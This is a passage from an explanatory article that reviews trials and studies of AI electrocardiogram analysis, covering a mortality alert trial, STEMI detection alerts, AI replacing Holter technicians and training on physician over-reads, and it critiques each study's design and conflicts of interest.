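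Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% of the others had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Among high-risk patients it was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and those in the alert group received more intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

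Lin and colleagues write that it is still unclear how the warning saved lives. It alerted physicians that a patient might die, without identifying a disease. In the control group, patients with high scores died more often from heart attacks, but also from cancer and sepsis. Physicians could not check the warning against the ECG waves and would have had to examine the patient for a cause.

The most dramatic difference was in cardiac deaths among high-risk patients, at 0.2% in the alert group and 2.4% in the control group. If the groups were of equal size, that is about two deaths compared with 19. With so few deaths, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio is wide, from 0.01 to 0.56. The alert group had about 56 fewer deaths overall, so the 17 fewer cardiac deaths among high-risk patients explain less than a third of the difference. The rest must have come from other causes of death,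 from patients without a warning, or from chance.

The same physicians treated patients in both groups, which could have distorted the result. The trial would underestimate the benefit if the warnings led physicians to watch all their patients more carefully, and overestimate it if flagged patients took intensive care beds or attention that control patients would otherwise have had.

A simpler alert might also have worked. Among higher-risk patients, the network's score rose with heart rate and with the Modified Early Warning Score, which hospitals calculate from routine bedside measurements. A trial comparing the ECG alert with one based on these measurements would show whether the network added anything beyond a prompt to look at the patient again. Many of the researchers may profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

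### Finding blocked arteries in an emergency

A blocked coronary artery often raises the ST segment, and doctors call the result an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI). They treat it by threading a catheter into the artery and opening it with a balloon as fast as possible. Unlike a low ejection fraction, a raised ST segment is visible on the trace, so the doctor who gets the alert can check it.

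The ARISE trial, also from Taiwan, tested STEMI alerts on 43,234 patients. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that, for emergency department patients who needed the procedure, the median time from arrival to balloon was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without them (p = 0.002).

The AI detected 88.8% of these heart attacks, and 88% of its alerts were correct. Brahmajee Nallamothu, a cardiologist quoted by MDedge, called the time saved "enormous" but wanted to know who the one in ten patients missed by the AI were. The median wait would fall even if a few patients waited much longer because the lack of an alert reassured their doctors, so it doesn't show whether the missed patients were harmed.

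Much of the recent publicity concerns Queen of Hearts, a model for detecting blocked arteries. UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025) reports that the model outperformed standard triage at three US hospitals. According to WCPO's *Study shows AI technology helps doctors detect severe heart attacks faster*, the model detected 553 of 601 confirmed heart attacks (92%), while standard care detected 427 (71%). Its false positive rate was below 8%, compared with over 40% for standard care.

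However, The Christ Hospital, where the lead researcher works, describes the study as retrospective. The researchers ran the model on old ECGs, so it could not have sped up anyone's treatment. They also included only the 1,032 patients whom doctors had recommended for emergency treatment. The 431 without a confirmed heart attack are 42% of that group, which is probably where the figure for standard care comes from. This sample includes the doctors' false alarms but not the many patients they correctly sent elsewhere, and the model might have raised false alarms about some of those patients.

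Many blocked arteries do not clearly raise the ST segment, and AI may have more to add in these cases. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced results from a study that ran AI alongside usual care. NDTV's *AI based ECG analysis shows higher accuracy in identifying occlusive heart attack* reports that, among the study's 1,490 patients, the AI detected 77% of heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, while human readers detected 42%. The study was prospective, which makes the comparison more convincing, but it did not test how clinicians performed when using the AI.

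Randomised trials are starting to fill that gap. Powerful Medical, which makes Queen of Hearts, says that one of them, DIFOCCULT-3, has confirmed the clinical impact of AI-guided diagnosis. A trial listed by Syfrah will randomise patients who have suspected heart attacks but do not meet the STEMI criteria. It will measure how soon they get treatment and how much heart muscle they lose, as measured by troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. FindATrial's *AI-assisted ECG to speed diagnosis and treatment of occlusion heart attacks* describes a Taiwanese trial, planned for about 212,000 patients, that links AI alerts to a pay-for-performance programme. If the programme covers only the alert group, the results will not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the payments.

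### Replacing the technician

Some patients wear an ECG monitor for days or weeks, which produces more data than a physician can look through. Technicians usually use software to screen the recording and pick out episodes for a report. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI could do the technicians' job.

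The researchers took recordings from 14,606 US patients, who had worn a two-lead monitor for 14 days on average between 2016 and 2019. As part of their normal work, 167 technicians had already annotated these recordings. The researchers then ran a model called DeepRhythmAI on the same recordings. Panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, judged 5,235 short strips without knowing how the AI or the technicians had labelled them.

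The table compares the AI and the technicians on rhythms the researchers classed as critical. "Found" is the share of patients with the arrhythmia in whom the AI or the technician detected it at least once, and "correct" is the share of detections that the panels confirmed.

| Arrhythmia | AI: found | Technicians: found | AI: correct | Technicians: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF, at least 30 seconds | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
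| Fast rhythm from the ventricles, at least 10 seconds | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Other fast rhythm from above the ventricles, at least 30 seconds | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| No heartbeat for at least 3.5 seconds | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete block between atria and ventricles | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| All critical arrhythmias | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

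Per 1,000 patients, the AI missed a critical arrhythmia in about three and the technicians in about 44. The AI raised 12 false alarms per 1,000 days of recording and the technicians raised five, or roughly 170 and 70 per 1,000 patients over two weeks of monitoring. For every 1,000 patients, a clinic that switched to the AI would catch the arrhythmia in 41 more but would also raise about 100 more false alarms, which looks like a good trade for most of these conditions.

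The technicians' disadvantage grew with the length of the recording. They were about eight times as likely as the AI to miss a critical arrhythmia when the patient wore the monitor for one or two days, and 18 times as likely when the patient wore it for eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest that fatigue and information overload may be responsible. The technicians' older software probably contributed too.

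Both the AI and the technicians may have missed more arrhythmias than the study counted, because the panels never saw an arrhythmia that neither had detected. These extra misses would not change which of them did better. Medicalgorithmics sells the monitor and makes the AI, and some of its employees took part in the research, though not in the steering group's meetings.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the AI could safely replace the technicians. The comparison supports this for detection, but it did not include the physician who would receive the AI's report. Without a technician, that physician would be the only human check and would see only the episodes the AI had selected, so they could reject false alarms but could not notice an arrhythmia the AI had missed. They would also have to reject nearly three out of four alarms for fast ventricular rhythms. The panels rejected these without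 seeing the AI's label. A busy physician who does see the label might accept some of the false alarms, and might also get so used to dismissing these alarms that they dismiss a real one.

### What can hospitals learn from over-reads?

Most ECG software in daily use is still conventional, and physicians correct its drafts. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite a 2022 study in which such software was wrong about STEMI in 26.5% of cases. Each correction leaves a record of the software's reading and the physician's revision, as in the Cedars-Sinai study, and hospitals have accumulated millions of these pairs.

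*Beyond Machine Interpretation* (Kwak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used more than two million ECGs, each read by both software and physicians, to test whether models learn more from the physicians' readings. The study used three training methods. The first was ordinary training on the diagnoses. In the second, self-training, a model trained on the physicians' readings labelled public ECGs, which then became further training examples. In the third, contrastive training, the model learned to match each ECG with its written report. A variant called NegCLIP also trained the model to reject reports that were similar but wrong. Models trained on the physicians' readings consistently did better than models trained on the software's, especially for rare but clinically important conditions.

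The advantage for rare conditions makes sense, because a model trained on only a few examples of a disease will learn it poorly if many of them are mislabelled. A model trained on physicians' diagnoses can also outperform the software that drafted those diagnoses. Cardiovascular Business reports that a network built by Hughes and colleagues had higher average F1 scores than both a group of expert cardiologists and GE Healthcare's ECG software.

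But an over-read is not an independent reading, because the physician has already seen the software's diagnosis and may let its mistakes stand.

Suppose software misreads 100 of 1,000 ECGs, and physicians correct 60 of these mistakes and leave 40 uncorrected, about the same proportion as in the Swedish study of false AF readings. If the physicians make no new mistakes, a hospital that treats their over-reads as the truth will calculate an error rate of 6% for its software instead of 10%. A new model that reads all 1,000 ECGs correctly will appear to be wrong on 40 of them, and a model that repeats the old software's mistakes will be marked correct on those 40.

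Over-reads can still be good training data. In this example, a model trained on the software's diagnoses would learn from 100 wrong labels, and one trained on the over-reads from only 40. To measure either model's accuracy, researchers need readers who have not seen the software's diagnosis, like Johnson and colleagues' panels, or a different test, such as an echocardiogram or an image of the coronary arteries.

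### Has any trial tested an explanation or a deferral by itself?

None of these trials separated the effect of an explanation or a deferral from the effect of the AI's reading. EAGLE compared sending an email, a report and reminders with sending nothing, and the mortality trial did the same with a report and a warning. Powerful Medical's software can show a saliency map with its reading, but a trial comparing AI-guided diagnosis with usual care can't show whether the map helped, did harm or went unnoticed.

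The alerts did not involve deferral either. In EAGLE, clinicians who got no email could look up a negative result in the record. The software did not flag uncertain cases for clinicians to decide themselves.

To test an explanation, researchers could send every clinician the same alert and randomly choose which alerts include a reason. If an explanation raised the share of flagged patients who get a scan from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,600 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 6% of ECGs flagged, as in EAGLE, the trial would need ECGs from more than 50,000 patients, over twice as many as EAGLE had. Researchers would also need to check the scan results, because an explanation could lead clinicians to order more scans without helping them choose the right patients.
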